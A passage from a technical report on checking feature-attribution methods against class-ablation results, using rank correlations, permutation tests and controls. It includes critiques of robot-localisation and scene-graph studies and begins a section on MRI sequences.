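| Sinks | 20 | 0.60 | 0.20 |
| Beds | 6 | 0.08 | 0.40 |
| Desks | 5 | 0.09 | 0.18 |
| Chairs | 4 | 0.10 | 0.15 |
| Lamps | 2 | 0.13 | 0.07 |

Method X shows that sinks matter far more than anything else, but it reverses the order of the other four categories. Method Y swaps only sinks and beds, but it gives beds twice the score of sinks.

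The Pearson correlation uses the scores themselves and measures how closely the two columns follow a straight line. It is 0.96 for X and 0.18 for Y. The scores for sinks are so far from those of the other categories that they largely determine the result.

Spearman's rho is the Pearson correlation of the ranks. Without ties, it equals

ρ = 1 − 6 Σ dᵢ² / (n(n² − 1))

where n is the number of categories and dᵢ is the difference between category i's two ranks. For X the differences are 0, 3, 1, 1 and 3, their squares add up to 20, and rho is 0. For Y the squares add up to 2, and rho is 0.9.

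Kendall's tau compares the order of each pair of categories in the two rankings. For n categories, if C pairs are in the same order in both rankings and D pairs are in opposite orders, then τ = (C − D) / (n(n − 1)/2). Five categories form ten pairs. X has four in the right order and six in the wrong order, so tau is −0.2. Y has nine in the right order and one in the wrong order, so tau is 0.8.

Tau-b adjusts for ties:

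τ_b = (C − D) / √((n₀ − n₁)(n₀ − n₂))

Here n₀ is the total number of pairs, n₁ the number tied in the reference, and n₂ the number tied in the attribution ranking. Suppose the experiment can show only that sinks matter more than the other four categories. Six of the ten pairs are then tied in the reference, and tau-b is 0.63 for X and 0.32 for Y, which reverses their earlier order. Against this reference, 0.63 is also the highest value possible for a method that ranks the categories without ties.

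Top-k overlap compares only the k highest-ranked categories from each ranking. A common version, the Jaccard index, divides the number of categories that appear in both top-k lists by the number that appear in at least one.

| Measure | X | Y | Question it answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pearson correlation | 0.96 | 0.18 | Do the scores rise in line with the drops? |
| Spearman's rho | 0 | 0.90 | How far is each category from its correct rank? |
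| Kendall's tau | −0.20 | 0.80 | How many pairs are in the right order? |
| Top-1 overlap | 1 | 0 | Does the same category come first? |
| Top-2 overlap | 0.33 | 1 | Do the same two categories lead? |

X is better for finding the single most damaging removal, and Y for telling which of any two categories matters more. Because the choice depends on the question, the experimenter needs to make it before seeing the results.

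Top-k overlap ignores order within the list. *A Comparative Study of Importance Attribution to Columns in Deep Learning* (Levi-Yosefi, Agmon and colleagues, 2026) uses a measure that includes it. Every category outside the top k receives the same rank, (n + k + 1)/2, so one that just misses the list gets no more credit than the one in last place. The measure adds up the differences in rank, divides by the largest possible total and subtracts the result from 1. For the top two categories in the example, this gives 0.6 for X and 0.8 for Y, a much smaller gap than the Jaccard index gives.

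### Comparing distributions instead of orders

The Jensen-Shannon divergence compares how two sets of scores are spread over the categories. The scores in each set must be non-negative and add up to 1. If P and Q are the two distributions and M is their average, the square root of the divergence, called the Jensen-Shannon distance, is

√([KL(P‖M) + KL(Q‖M)] / 2), where KL(P‖M) = Σᵢ pᵢ log₂(pᵢ/mᵢ)

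The distance is 0 for identical distributions and 1 for distributions that do not overlap. Dividing the five accuracy drops by their total of 37 points turns the reference into a distribution. Method X's distance from this reference is 0.16 and method Y's is 0.32, so X again looks better even though it reverses four of the five categories. The calculation would fail if removing a category raised accuracy, because that category would have a negative share.

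Researchers also use the distance to compare a model's attributions before and after a removal. Panagiotaki, De Martini and Kunze (2023), in *Semantic Interpretation and Validation of Graph Attention-based Explanations for GNN Models*, studied a network that estimates a vehicle's movement from two successive laser scans. They masked classes of points, such as poles or sidewalks, and measured how far the network's attention weights shifted and how much its error changed. When they masked one class at a time, the shift in attention and the change in error had a strong linear correlation.

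The shift in attention after a category is removed is not the same as the attention that category received beforehand. If a category with a share of 0.60 is removed and the others keep their proportions, the distance between the old and new distributions is 0.63. For a category with a share of 0.08, it is 0.20. When the proportions stay fixed like this, the shift depends only on the original share. If the network also changes the proportions among the remaining categories, the distance can only increase, so a category with a small share can cause a large shift.

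Panagiotaki and colleagues found that two effects of the same removal tend to be large together. This correlation does not establish that the original attention weights predict which removals will do the most damage. When they masked classes one at a time, they found no clear ordering, which they attributed to the classes' very similar attention scores.

### Why a handful of categories proves little

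An exact permutation test shows how likely the observed agreement would be by chance. The experimenter keeps the ablation results fixed, lists every possible order of the attribution scores and calculates the statistic for each. The p-value is the share of orders that agree at least as strongly as the observed one. A two-sided test also counts orders that disagree at least that strongly.

Four categories can be ranked in 24 orders, of which one matches the reference exactly and one reverses it. Even perfect agreement therefore has a two-sided p-value of 2/24, or 0.083, so a single comparison of four categories can't be significant at the usual 5% level in a two-sided test. This applies to the many brain-scan models that take four MRI sequences. A one-sided test would give 1/24, or 0.042, but the experimenter must choose it in advance, and a single swapped pair would still make the result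 non-significant.

| Categories | Possible orders | Two-sided p for perfect agreement | Rho needed at 5% | Tau needed at 5% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 24 | 0.083 | Impossible | Impossible |
| 5 | 120 | 0.017 | 1 | 1 |
| 6 | 720 | 0.003 | 0.886 | 0.867 |
| 8 | 40,320 | Below 0.001 | 0.738 | 0.643 |
| 10 | 3,628,800 | Below 0.001 | 0.648 | 0.511 |

Method Y's rho of 0.9 is weak evidence of agreement, because five of the 120 possible orders do at least as well, giving a two-sided p-value of 0.083. Method X's Pearson correlation of 0.96 is even weaker evidence. One order in five gives sinks the highest score, and all of these orders produce a correlation at least that high, so the exact p-value is 0.20.

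Statistical software often calculates the p-value with an approximation based on the t-distribution, which is unreliable for so few categories. The approximation gives method Y a p-value of 0.037, wrongly suggesting a significant result. It also gives a p-value of 0 for perfect agreement, regardless of the number of categories.

With six categories, the choice of statistic can decide whether a result is significant at the 0.05 level. If the two rankings differ only in the order of two separate pairs of neighbours, rho is 0.886 with a p-value of 0.033, and tau is 0.733 with a p-value of 0.056. An experimenter who tries both and reports the better one makes a false positive more likely.

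With few categories, the test has little power to distinguish a good attribution method from a random one, so a non-significant result is not evidence that the method is wrong.

Repeating the experiment on the same model makes each category's measured effect more precise, but it does not add categories. Ten runs with four categories produce 40 pairs of numbers, and there are still only 24 possible rankings of the categories. Calculating a p-value as if the 40 pairs came from 40 independent categories would greatly overstate the evidence.

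Separately trained models can instead support the conclusion that agreement is positive on average across models trained in this way. One suitable test is a sign-flip permutation test, which calculates how often randomly reversing the signs of the results would give an average at least as far from zero as the observed one. Kraft, Theissler and colleagues (2025) used such a test in *Assessing the Real-World Utility of Explainable AI for Arousal Diagnostics* to compare how well people detect brief disturbances in sleep recordings with and without AI help. With eight participants there are 2⁸ = 256 combinations of signs, so the smallest possible two-sided p-value is 0.008. Five models would give 32 combinations and a minimum of 0.063, and six would give a minimum of 0.031. Even a significant result would apply only to the categories tested.

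Weak agreement can be statistically significant when there are many items to rank. In *Evaluating the Causal Faithfulness of SHAP as a Candidate Attribution Method*, Xie and Al-Moubayed (2026) ranked 116 features that a sparse autoencoder had extracted from the language model GPT-2 Small. They trained small classifiers (probes) to predict the sentiment of film reviews from these features, and applied attribution methods to the probes. They then boosted each feature inside the language model and measured how much this shifted its output between "wonderful" and "awful". For the linear probe, the rho between SHAP scores and the size of these shifts was 0.256. This was significant, but one ranking accounts for less than 7% of the variance in the other.

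Xie and Al-Moubayed ran 15 such tests, and six remained significant after they corrected for the chance of false positives. Three of the six are the same result, because SHAP, Integrated Gradients and a simpler gradient method give identical scores for a linear probe. They also tested the size of an effect separately from its direction. The linear probe's own weights predicted direction fairly well, with a rho of 0.410, but had no significant relationship with size. SHAP had the opposite pattern. Studies therefore need to state whether they kept the signs of the scores.

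### Controls for the comparison

The most basic control is to check how well the reference ranking agrees with itself, by splitting the test photographs into two halves, carrying out the removals on each half, and correlating the results. An unstable reference limits how closely any attribution ranking can agree with it. For Pearson correlations with independent errors, the expected ceiling is the square root of the product of the two rankings' self-correlations. If the reference's self-correlation is 0.64 and the attribution scores are perfectly stable, the ceiling is 0.8.

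Attribution rankings also need to be checked for stability. Hameed and colleagues used Kendall's tau to determine how many baseline examples they needed for a stable ranking, and found that 50 gave an order similar to that from the full training data. Two estimates of the same quantity can also disagree, even when both calculations have converged. Levi-Yosefi and colleagues estimated the Shapley values of database columns in two ways, and the results often matched perfectly for the top columns but frequently differed further down.

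A second control ranks the categories by size alone, using the number of objects, pixels or words in each. If this ranking agrees with the reference as well as an attribution method does, the comparison provides no evidence that the method detected anything beyond size. An attribution method can also score well just by registering which items are present, since removing an absent item has no effect. Xie and Al-Moubayed found that, in single sentences, SHAP scores calculated for the sentence predicted the size of removal effects much better than scores averaged over many sentences. For the linear probe, the mean rho was 0.414 for the sentence's own scores and −0.269 for the averaged scores. The advantage disappeared when they considered only features active in the sentence, where the values were 0.202 and 0.285.

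Removing the same number of random items tests whether the damage comes from the category or just from the amount removed. For the 100 sinks, the experimenter would remove 100 random objects, repeat this several times, and compare the average drop with the 20-point drop for sinks. The random objects should also be similar in size to the sinks, since erasing 100 beds alters more of the image than erasing 100 lamps. Panagiotaki and colleagues included a mask of three random classes, but acknowledged that the number of points removed affected the error for their larger masks, so they relied mainly on single classes. Removing as many random points as each class contains would have more directly separated the effect of the class from the effect of the amount removed.

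The last control is a noise threshold, below which the experimenter treats effects as zero or differences as ties. In the room example, one percentage point is two photographs. The 2-point drop for lamps could come from seven correct answers becoming wrong and three wrong answers becoming correct. If lamps had no effect, a split at least this uneven would occur 34% of the time. The ranks of beds, desks and chairs are also uncertain, because neighbouring categories differ by only two photographs.

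Levi-Yosefi and colleagues group together scores that lie within 1% of the range between the highest and lowest score. This prevents trivial differences from affecting the ranking, but the threshold does not reflect how noisy the scores are. In the room example, 1% of the range is 0.18 points, less than the effect of one photograph on the score, so all five categories would remain separate. A threshold based on repeated runs or resampled photographs would be more appropriate.

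### Recent practice

Kraft and colleagues compared three agreement measures on the explanations used in their sleep study: Spearman's rho, the Pearson correlation and cosine similarity, which is the Pearson correlation without first subtracting the averages. They applied two attribution methods, DeepLIFT and GradientSHAP, to one sleep disturbance and compared the scores over time for each recording channel, such as breathing or muscle activity. Pearson and cosine mostly ranked the channels alike, while Spearman gave noticeably different results because it was more sensitive to small shifts in the timing of peaks. They chose Spearman because they wanted to know whether the methods agreed on when a channel mattered.

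Cosine similarity can be high simply because all the scores are positive. In the room example, method Y has a cosine similarity of 0.72 but a Pearson correlation of only 0.18.

The level of detail made an even bigger difference in the sleep data. Within most channels, the two methods' scores over time had a weak Spearman correlation. But when Kraft and colleagues added up the positive scores in each channel and ranked the channels, the two methods' rankings had a rho of 0.93. Class ablation also uses combined scores, so it can hide the same kind of disagreement. The sleep comparison covered one event and involved no removals, so it can't show whether either method was right.

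Correlated features create a further problem, because two rankings may have different top features that carry the same information. *MCIR* (Sengupta, Maharjan and colleagues, 2026) introduces an attribution method that scores the information a feature adds beyond its closest correlates, and it compares rankings with a measure called Group-Jaccard. Group-Jaccard puts features with an absolute correlation of at least 0.85 into one group, replaces each top-ranked feature with its group, and calculates the overlap between the two lists of groups. If one ranking's top two features are sinks and cookers and the other's are sinks and refrigerators, the ordinary Jaccard index is 0.33, but Group-Jaccard is 1 when cookers and refrigerators belong to the same group.

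Grouping can lower agreement, because several shared features from one group count as only one match. Sengupta and colleagues ranked 561 features from smartphone motion sensors and compared each method's top 30 on the full data with its top 30 on a 60% sample. Grouping raised the overlap from 0.627 to 0.655 for MCIR but lowered it from 0.767 to 0.725 for PCIR, an earlier score that ignores correlations between features.

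Researchers added 40 near-copies of one important feature to a simulated household-energy dataset and measured the effect on the four original features. They found that stable scores do not guarantee a stable ranking. PCIR's scores changed less than half as much as MCIR's, but its ranking changed more. Kendall's tau-b between the original and new rankings was 0 for PCIR and 0.47 for MCIR.

The same dataset shows why top-k overlap should be compared with the overlap expected by chance. It has 20 features, and two ways of estimating MCIR produced top-ten lists with a Jaccard index of 0.40. Two random lists of ten would share five features on average, which corresponds to an index of 0.33. The two estimates agreed more convincingly over the whole ranking, with a rho of 0.73.

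Sengupta and colleagues warn that agreement between two attribution methods does not show that either is correct. On the motion-sensor data, MCIR had a rho of 0.83 with PCIR but only 0.07 to 0.13 with SHAP, SAGE and HSIC, which measure importance in other ways.

In the GPT-2 experiment, Xie and Al-Moubayed found rhos of 0.42 to 0.80 between SHAP, Integrated Gradients and the simpler gradient method for a probe with one hidden layer. The methods' rhos with the size of the measured effects were only 0.20 to 0.28. Part of this gap may arise because the attribution methods explained the probe, while the interventions measured the behaviour of the language model itself.

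## Removing object classes from a trained robot-localisation model

Researchers at the University of Oxford have twice used class removal to check explanations of networks that locate a robot or vehicle. In 2023, Panagiotaki and colleagues removed classes such as poles and sidewalks from laser scans of streets to see whether attention weights show what a network relies on. In 2025, Bissessur and colleagues removed object classes from a map of an office and compared four attribution methods. Neither group retrained its network after removing classes, so both experiments tested the original model.

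### Street scans and attention weights

The 2023 experiment examined SEM-GAT, a network that Panagiotaki, De Martini and colleagues built to estimate a vehicle's movement (*SEM-GAT*, 2023). A lidar scanner on the vehicle records its surroundings as a cloud of points. SEM-GAT takes two successive clouds, links points in one to nearby points of the same class in the other, and gives each link an attention weight. The weights go straight into the formula that aligns the two clouds, so a link with a weight of zero has no influence on the result. During training, the network also learned to give high weights to links between points that truly match. Attention in SEM-GAT is therefore close to a confidence score, and is more likely to be related to performance than in networks where attention is an intermediate step.

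The scans come from the KITTI dataset, which contains eleven labelled drives, numbered 00 to 10, through towns and countryside and along a highway. For each drive, Panagiotaki and colleagues ranked the classes by average attention weight. Poles or sidewalks came first on every drive except the highway, where fences did. They then masked the top three classes one at a time, the top three together, the top five together, and three random classes. They masked classes in two ways, by removing the points from the input and by leaving the points in but setting their attention weights to zero in the last layer.

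They compared the shift in attention after each removal with the change in the network's error. To measure the change in error, they added the absolute change in rotation error, in degrees, to the absolute change in position error, in metres, and averaged the sum over the scans. They regard the strong linear correlation for single classes as proof that attention weights are valid indicators of importance, but they show the correlation only in a plot and give no coefficient.

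Their detailed results give reasons for doubt. The table shows the change in error (multiplied by 100) on five of the eleven drives when they removed points from the input.

| Drive | Top class | Second class | Third class | Top three together | Three random classes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 00 | 1.990 | 1.998 | 2.017 | 1.019 | 1.463 |
| 01 | 0.128 | 0.115 | 0.162 | Failed | 0.540 |
| 05 | 0.687 | 0.711 | 0.756 | 2.592 | 0.137 |
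| 07 | 2.099 | 2.108 | 2.281 | 0.837 | 0.034 |
| 10 | 0.590 | 0.696 | 0.560 | 2.314 | 0.331 |

On any one drive, the largest of the three single-class values is at most 41% above the smallest, and on five of the eleven drives the gap is under 5%. Between drives, however, the average single-class value varies 16-fold. If the plot combines all the drives, the correlation may arise mostly because any removal disturbs the network more on some drives than on others. It would then provide little evidence about which classes matter within a scene.

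Within individual drives, the order of the classes by effect hardly follows their order by attention. The class with the highest attention caused the largest change on only one of the eleven drives, while random guessing would pick the right class on three or four. When the attention weights were set to zero instead, the highest-attention class caused the largest change on three drives. Panagiotaki and colleagues cite drive 00 as a case where the top class caused the largest change, but in their table the third-ranked class did, by about 1%.

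They explain the lack of a clear order by the classes' similar attention scores. But the scores are similar because the experiment masked only the top three classes individually. On drive 00, poles had an average weight of 0.55 and fences 0.44, while traffic signs had 0.08. The experiment would also need to remove low-attention classes one at a time to show whether attention separates the classes that matter from those that don't.

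The three random classes come closest to such a test. On seven drives, removing all three changed the error less than removing any one of the top classes, as one would expect if attention were a good guide. But some of these random classes were also small. On drive 07 they were bicycles, traffic signs and miscellaneous vehicles, and removing them barely changed the error. On drive 01 they included terrain and cars, and removing them changed the error more than three times as much as removing any top class.

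The larger masks also confound importance with size. Removing the top five classes made the calculation fail on six drives, because too few points or too little confidence remained. On four drives, removing the top three classes together changed the error less than removing any one of them alone. Opposing effects may have cancelled out, or the measurements may be unstable.

Using absolute changes also counts improvements as importance. If removing cars made the estimates more accurate because some cars were moving, cars would score as highly as a class whose removal reduced accuracy by the same amount. That is acceptable in a measure of influence, but Panagiotaki and colleagues use the results to identify classes that contribute to better performance. The changes are also small. On drives 06 to 10, SEM-GAT's average errors were 0.13 to 0.18 metres and 0.23 to 0.32 degrees, and removing one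 class changed their sum by about 1% to 6%.

The idea of checking attention against accuracy came from *GCN-SE* by Fan, Yao and Joe-Wong (2021), who carried out the check more thoroughly. Their network classifies the nodes of a graph that changes over time, such as one linking researchers who have written papers together, and uses attention to weight the time steps. They masked each time step in turn, kept the sign of the change in accuracy, and averaged the results over at least 20 runs. The correlation between attention and lost accuracy was 0.76 on one dataset and between 0.38 and 0.48 on the other three. For comparison, weights that simply decayed with age had correlations between −0.26 and 0.03.

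That comparison makes the positive results more convincing, but each dataset has only 10 to 12 time steps, and only the 0.76 is significant at the 5% level. Fan and colleagues also retrained a simpler network after each masking, so their results do not show how much the original model used each time step.

### A map of an office

Bissessur and colleagues removed every object class, not just the top-ranked ones, and tested saliency, Integrated Gradients and Shapley value sampling as well as attention. Their network recognises places in a simulated office. The map is a scene graph with about 1,300 nodes for places where the robot could be and 110 for objects. Links connect neighbouring places to each other and each place to the objects visible from it. An object node contains only the object's class, and place nodes contain no description, so the network has to recognise a place from the classes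 of the objects around it and how they are connected.

Information passes along the links in two rounds, and an attention layer then gathers information from further away. The network outputs a list of 32 numbers for each place, and it learned to produce similar lists for the same place in two versions of the office, between which objects had moved. To locate the robot, the system ranks the places on the map by how similar their lists are to the current one, and any place within 4 metres counts as correct. The top-ranked place was correct about 17% of the time, and the top ten included a correct place about 85% of the time. These results are modest partly because the model deliberately leaves out geometry to isolate the effect of the object classes.

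Attention has a less direct role here than in SEM-GAT. By the time the attention layer weights an object node, two rounds of message passing have already mixed in information from its neighbours. The network can also do fairly well without attention. A version with three rounds of message passing and no attention layer reached a PR-AUC of 0.61, compared with 0.72 for the full model.

The office contains 35 computers, 28 chairs, 15 trash cans, 13 plants, 11 couches and 8 paintings. Bissessur and colleagues expected computers and chairs to be moderately useful because they are everywhere, and paintings and couches to be strong landmarks because they are rare. They also expected chairs and trash cans to lose importance because people move them.

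The reference ranking is based on each class's change in PR-AUC divided by its frequency. The attribution rankings are unusual in that a class ranks high if removing it greatly changes the nodes' importance scores. Each method scored every node before and after the removal, and the ranking uses the Jensen-Shannon divergence between the two sets of scores, also divided by the class's frequency.

They repeated the analysis in three runs. The table lists the classes from most to least important.

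| Ranking | Run 1 | Run 2 | Run 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Class ablation | Trash can, couch, painting, plant, chair, computer | Trash can, couch, plant, painting, chair, computer | Trash can, couch, plant, chair, painting, computer |
| Attention | Couch, plant, trash can, painting, chair, computer | Couch, plant, trash can, painting, chair, computer | Couch, plant, trash can, painting, chair, computer |
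| Integrated Gradients | Trash can, plant, chair, computer, couch, painting | Trash can, plant, chair, couch, computer, painting | Trash can, plant, chair, couch, computer, painting |
| Shapley value sampling | Couch, painting, trash can, plant, computer, chair | Couch, painting, trash can, computer, chair, plant | Computer, couch, chair, trash can, painting, plant |
| Saliency | Plant, trash can, chair, computer, couch, painting | Plant, chair, computer, trash can, couch, painting | Plant, trash can, couch, chair, computer, painting |

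In run 2 of the class ablation, the published table lists couch both second and last and leaves out computer, apparently a misprint. The table above lists computer last, because computers came last in the other two runs and Bissessur and colleagues name trash cans and couches as the classes with the largest effects.

### How well the rankings agree

Bissessur and colleagues conclude that Integrated Gradients and attention are the most reliable methods, partly because their rankings are closest to the class-ablation ranking, but they give no correlations to support this. The values of Spearman's rho below, and the other rank correlations for this experiment, are this report's own calculations from the published rankings. The last row ranks the classes from rarest to most common, without using the model.

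| Ranking compared with class ablation | Run 1 | Run 2 | Run 3 | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Attention | 0.71 | 0.83 | 0.77 | 0.77 |
| Integrated Gradients | 0.14 | 0.60 | 0.77 | 0.50 |
| Shapley value sampling | 0.77 | 0.37 | −0.26 | 0.30 |
| Saliency | −0.03 | −0.26 | 0.77 | 0.16 |
| Rarest to commonest | 0.60 | 0.49 | 0.26 | 0.45 |

The means support the conclusion that attention and Integrated Gradients agree best with the reference. But no single rho reaches 0.886, the threshold for significance in a two-sided test with six classes. The highest, 0.83 for attention in run 2, has a p-value of 0.058 and depends on how the misprint was corrected. If couch were the last entry and computer the second, it would be −0.31.

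Combining the three runs is still inconclusive. Because attention ranked the classes identically each time, an exact test can compare its mean of 0.77 with the means for all 720 possible orders of the classes. The two-sided p-value is 0.064. Bissessur and colleagues do not define a run precisely, so the three may not be independent. Even if they are, they all involve the same six classes in the same office.

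The reference ranking is fairly stable, with correlations of 0.83 to 0.94 between runs. The large changes in agreement for saliency and Shapley value sampling must therefore come mainly from the attribution rankings. Saliency uses no random sampling, so its rise from −0.26 to 0.77 reflects some difference between the runs. Shapley value sampling draws random orders, and drawing too few could make its ranking unstable. Redundancy among the classes could also explain its low agreement. In run 3, for example, Shapley value sampling ranked computers first, but the ablation ranked them last. Removing computers together with other classes would help show whether redundancy was the cause.

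Integrated Gradients was the best of the four methods at finding the single most important class, but attention was better at ordering the classes overall. Integrated Gradients put trash cans first in all three runs, matching the reference, and no other method did so in any run. The rankings from the two recommended methods do not agree closely with each other, with a rho of 0.09 in run 1 and 0.37 in each of the other two.

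Bissessur and colleagues also say the methods broadly agree that chairs and computers are the least useful classes. The rankings only partly support this. Integrated Gradients ranked chairs third in every run, and both it and saliency always ranked paintings last.

### The effect of dividing by frequency

The ranking by rarity in the last row, which requires only counting the objects, has a mean of 0.45. It does almost as well as Integrated Gradients and better than Shapley value sampling and saliency. This may be because the model relies more on rare objects. Bissessur and colleagues favour this explanation, and compare it to the way text-search systems give less weight to common words. But dividing by frequency can produce the same pattern even if the model has no such preference.

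Suppose that removing any one of the six classes lowers PR-AUC by 0.01. The classes are then equally important as wholes, but dividing the drop by the number of objects in each class gives a clear ranking.

| Class | Objects | Drop in PR-AUC | Drop per 1,000 objects |
|---|---|---|---|
| Painting | 8 | 0.01 | 1.25 |
| Couch | 11 | 0.01 | 0.91 |
| Plant | 13 | 0.01 | 0.77 |
| Trash can | 15 | 0.01 | 0.67 |
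| Chair | 28 | 0.01 | 0.36 |
| Computer | 35 | 0.01 | 0.29 |

Computers would rank above paintings only if their total effect were more than 4.4 times as large. They could therefore have a larger total effect than paintings, couches or plants and still come last in the published ranking. Someone deciding whether the robot can do without detecting computers needs to know the total effect, which the published rankings do not give.

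Noise makes the problem worse. There is no obvious reason for random variation in PR-AUC between tests to grow in proportion to the number of objects removed, so dividing it by a small count makes it look like a large effect per object. O'Meara and Beaulieu (2024), in *Noise leads to the perceived increase in evolutionary rates over short time scales*, describe the same problem in biology, where evolution appears to run faster over short periods. A rate is an amount of change divided by time, and measurement errors do not shrink when the period is short. When they shuffled the amounts of change among the time periods, the pattern remained. In their largest dataset, with 5,886 observations, a model fitted to the real rates explained 86.9% of the variation in those rates, while the same kind of model fitted to shuffled data explained an average of 85.6% of it.

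A similar shuffle would work for class ablation. The experimenter would reassign the raw drops to the classes at random, divide them by the true counts, and count how often the resulting ranking matched the attribution ranking as closely as the real one did. This needs the raw drops, which the published table of rankings does not include.

Trash cans came first in every run although they are only the fourth-rarest class, so frequency cannot fully explain the reference ranking. For them to rank first, the total effect of removing them must have been at least 1.9 times that of removing paintings and 1.4 times that of removing couches. Their first place is the clearest finding of the experiment, and it contradicts the expectation that the model would learn to give less weight to objects that people move. Bissessur and colleagues suggest that trash cans are informative because of their surroundings.

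Dividing both rankings by the same counts creates a further difficulty, because it can make them agree even if the drops in performance and the shifts in attribution are unrelated. Fukutani, Hampton and colleagues (2026), in *When normalization induces correlation*, demonstrate the effect with three independent variables, X, Y and Z. Subtracting Z from both X and Y produces an expected correlation of

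Var(Z) / √((Var(X) + Var(Z)) · (Var(Y) + Var(Z)))

where Var is the variance. If the three variances are equal, this comes to 0.5. In their simulations, rank correlations were affected as well, and larger samples did not reduce the problem. The result carries over to division when all the values are positive, because dividing by a count means subtracting its logarithm, and taking logarithms leaves ranks unchanged.

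The size of this effect on the attribution rankings depends on whether the experimenter uses the Jensen-Shannon divergence or its square root. Suppose a method gives all 110 objects the same score, and the remaining scores stay equal after a removal. The divergence is then 0.037 for removing the 8 paintings and 0.181 for removing the 35 computers. Dividing each value by the number of objects removed gives 0.0047 and 0.0052, which are nearly equal, as they should be. But with the square root, which the 2023 study uses, the divided values are 0.024 for paintings and 0.012 for computers. The full ranking would then run from the rarest class to the most common, even though the method scored every object equally. Bissessur and colleagues refer to the divergence but give no formula, so it is unclear whether their rankings have this bias.

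The published rankings suggest that rarity affected the methods differently. Attention's ranking correlates with the order from rarest to most common class (rho = 0.66). Integrated Gradients has values of −0.49, −0.26 and −0.26, so it tended to rank common classes slightly higher. Its agreement with the reference therefore can't come simply from favouring rare classes, and its rankings don't show the preference for rare objects that Bissessur and colleagues describe.

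Fukutani and colleagues recommend partial correlation, which measures how closely two variables agree after allowing for a third. Applying it to the ranks here, with rarity as the third variable, changes the order of the methods.

| Method | Mean rho | Mean after allowing for rarity |
|---|---|---|
| Attention | 0.77 | 0.71 |
| Integrated Gradients | 0.50 | 0.79 |
| Shapley value sampling | 0.30 | 0.20 |
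| Saliency | 0.16 | 0.39 |

With six classes, these adjusted values are too uncertain to establish that Integrated Gradients is better than attention. Attention's lead does depend on how one treats frequency, but both methods stay ahead of the other two either way.

Even without any division, the two rankings would not be fully independent, because both depend on what happens after the same removal. The training data never included an office with an entire class missing. If a removal disrupts the network because the input is unlike its training data, PR-AUC may fall and the attribution scores may shift together, whatever scores the method gave the class beforehand. A cleaner test would rank the classes by their scores in the intact office and, as a control, remove equal numbers of random objects.

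### Necessity and sufficiency

Bissessur and colleagues also ran a test on individual nodes, which doesn't involve class counts. For each pair of a place on the map and the same place in the altered office, they calculated how similar the network's two outputs were. They then measured the similarity twice more, once without the nodes that an attribution method ranked highest in the altered version and once with only those nodes.

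The first change measures necessity and the second sufficiency:

Δ⁺ = |similarity without the top nodes − original similarity|

Δ⁻ = |original similarity − similarity with only the top nodes|

A good explanation has a large Δ⁺, because the network needs the nodes, and a small Δ⁻, because those nodes are nearly enough on their own. The characterisation score combines the two as a harmonic mean, which is low if either part is low. With equal weights it is

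2 · Δ⁺ · (1 − Δ⁻) / (Δ⁺ + 1 − Δ⁻)

Suppose the original similarity is 0.9. Removing the top fifth of the nodes lowers it to 0.3, and keeping only that fifth gives 0.8. Then Δ⁺ is 0.6, Δ⁻ is 0.1, and the score is 0.72. If keeping only the top fifth gave 0.2, Δ⁻ would be 0.7 and the score would fall to 0.40.

Integrated Gradients had the highest characterisation scores overall. Attention came second when the test selected only a small share of the nodes, but did less well as the share grew. This suggests that attention identifies the few most important nodes but ranks the rest less reliably. Bissessur and colleagues still prefer attention when speed matters, because the network already calculates the attention weights.

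They plotted these results for run 1 only, and in that run a different method did best on each test. Integrated Gradients did best on necessity and sufficiency, but its rho with the class ablation was 0.14. Shapley value sampling had the highest rho, at 0.77. The node test therefore does not confirm the ranking from class ablation, although Integrated Gradients and attention are among the better methods on both tests when the ablation results are averaged over all three runs.

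The tests might differ for good reasons. A method can pick out the right trash can at each location and still misjudge trash cans as a class. The tests also measure different outcomes. PR-AUC depends on how well the similarities separate correct matches from incorrect ones. If removing some nodes reduced a place's similarity to its true match and to all the wrong places by the same amount, Δ⁺ would be large but the robot would still choose the correct place.

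The score also has weaknesses when applied to similarities. *A Survey of Explainable Graph Neural Networks* (2022) describes the usual version, which uses predicted probabilities. These can't change by more than 1, so 1 − Δ⁻ is never negative. With similarities it can be, because a cosine similarity can change by up to 2 and an unscaled product of two outputs by even more. Because Δ⁺ uses an absolute value, removing misleading nodes also counts as evidence of necessity if it raises the similarity, the same problem as in the 2023 experiment.

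Off-distribution inputs also affect the office test when it keeps only a few nodes of a scene. In *Towards Robust Fidelity for Evaluating Explainability of Graph Neural Networks*, Zheng, Shirani and colleagues (2023) give the example of a network that predicts whether molecules cause mutations. The correct explanation may be a group of atoms with just two bonds, but a graph that small is unlike any whole molecule in the training data. The network may misjudge it, making a correct explanation appear insufficient. Zheng and colleagues propose modified scores that are less sensitive to such changes, and found that these agreed better with known correct explanations.

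A larger benchmark gives stronger evidence for one part of the Oxford ranking. In *Measuring What Matters*, Nerini, Zaffaroni and colleagues (2026) tested eight explanation methods on graph networks across ten tasks, producing about two million explanations. They replaced input features, in the order each method ranked them, with values from real examples that had a different prediction, and compared the result with random orders. Their score is the share of steps at which the method's order lowered the model's output more than a random order did, so guessing should score about 0.5.

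| Type of task | Integrated Gradients | Saliency |
|---|---|---|
| Classifying nodes | 0.94 | 0.61 |
| Predicting a number for each node | 0.90 | 0.57 |
| Classifying links | 0.87 | 0.51 |
| Predicting a number for each link | 0.77 | 0.56 |

Integrated Gradients clearly outperformed saliency on all four types of task, as it did on average in the office. A simpler method, which multiplies each input by its gradient, performed about as well and in most cases took far less time. Nerini and colleagues did not test attention weights or Shapley value sampling, so their benchmark does not show whether attention deserves its first place in the comparison with class ablation.

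## Removing MRI sequences in every combination

A brain MRI usually produces several images of the same tissue, called sequences, each made with different scanner settings. Brain-tumour studies commonly use four. T1 shows anatomy, and T1C is a T1 scan made after injecting a contrast agent that brightens some tumour tissue. T2 shows fluid, and FLAIR suppresses the signal from the fluid that normally surrounds the brain so that swelling stands out. A network that takes these four sequences has only four input categories, so an experimenter can test all 16 combinations and calculate exact Shapley values instead of relying on removing one sequence at a time.

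Researchers had already been adding up heatmap values for each sequence without removing sequences to check the totals. *Relevance analysis of MRI sequences for automatic liver tumor segmentation* (2019) did this for 20 patients. The researchers expected the sequence used to draw the correct tumour outlines to be the most relevant, but it was not always. Without that check, they could not tell whether the network made little use of that sequence or the heatmaps were wrong.

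*Evaluating Explainable AI on a Multi-Modal Medical Imaging Task* (Jin, Li and Hamarneh, 2022) builds a reference of this kind for brain scans and compares 16 heatmap methods with it.

### The reference ranking

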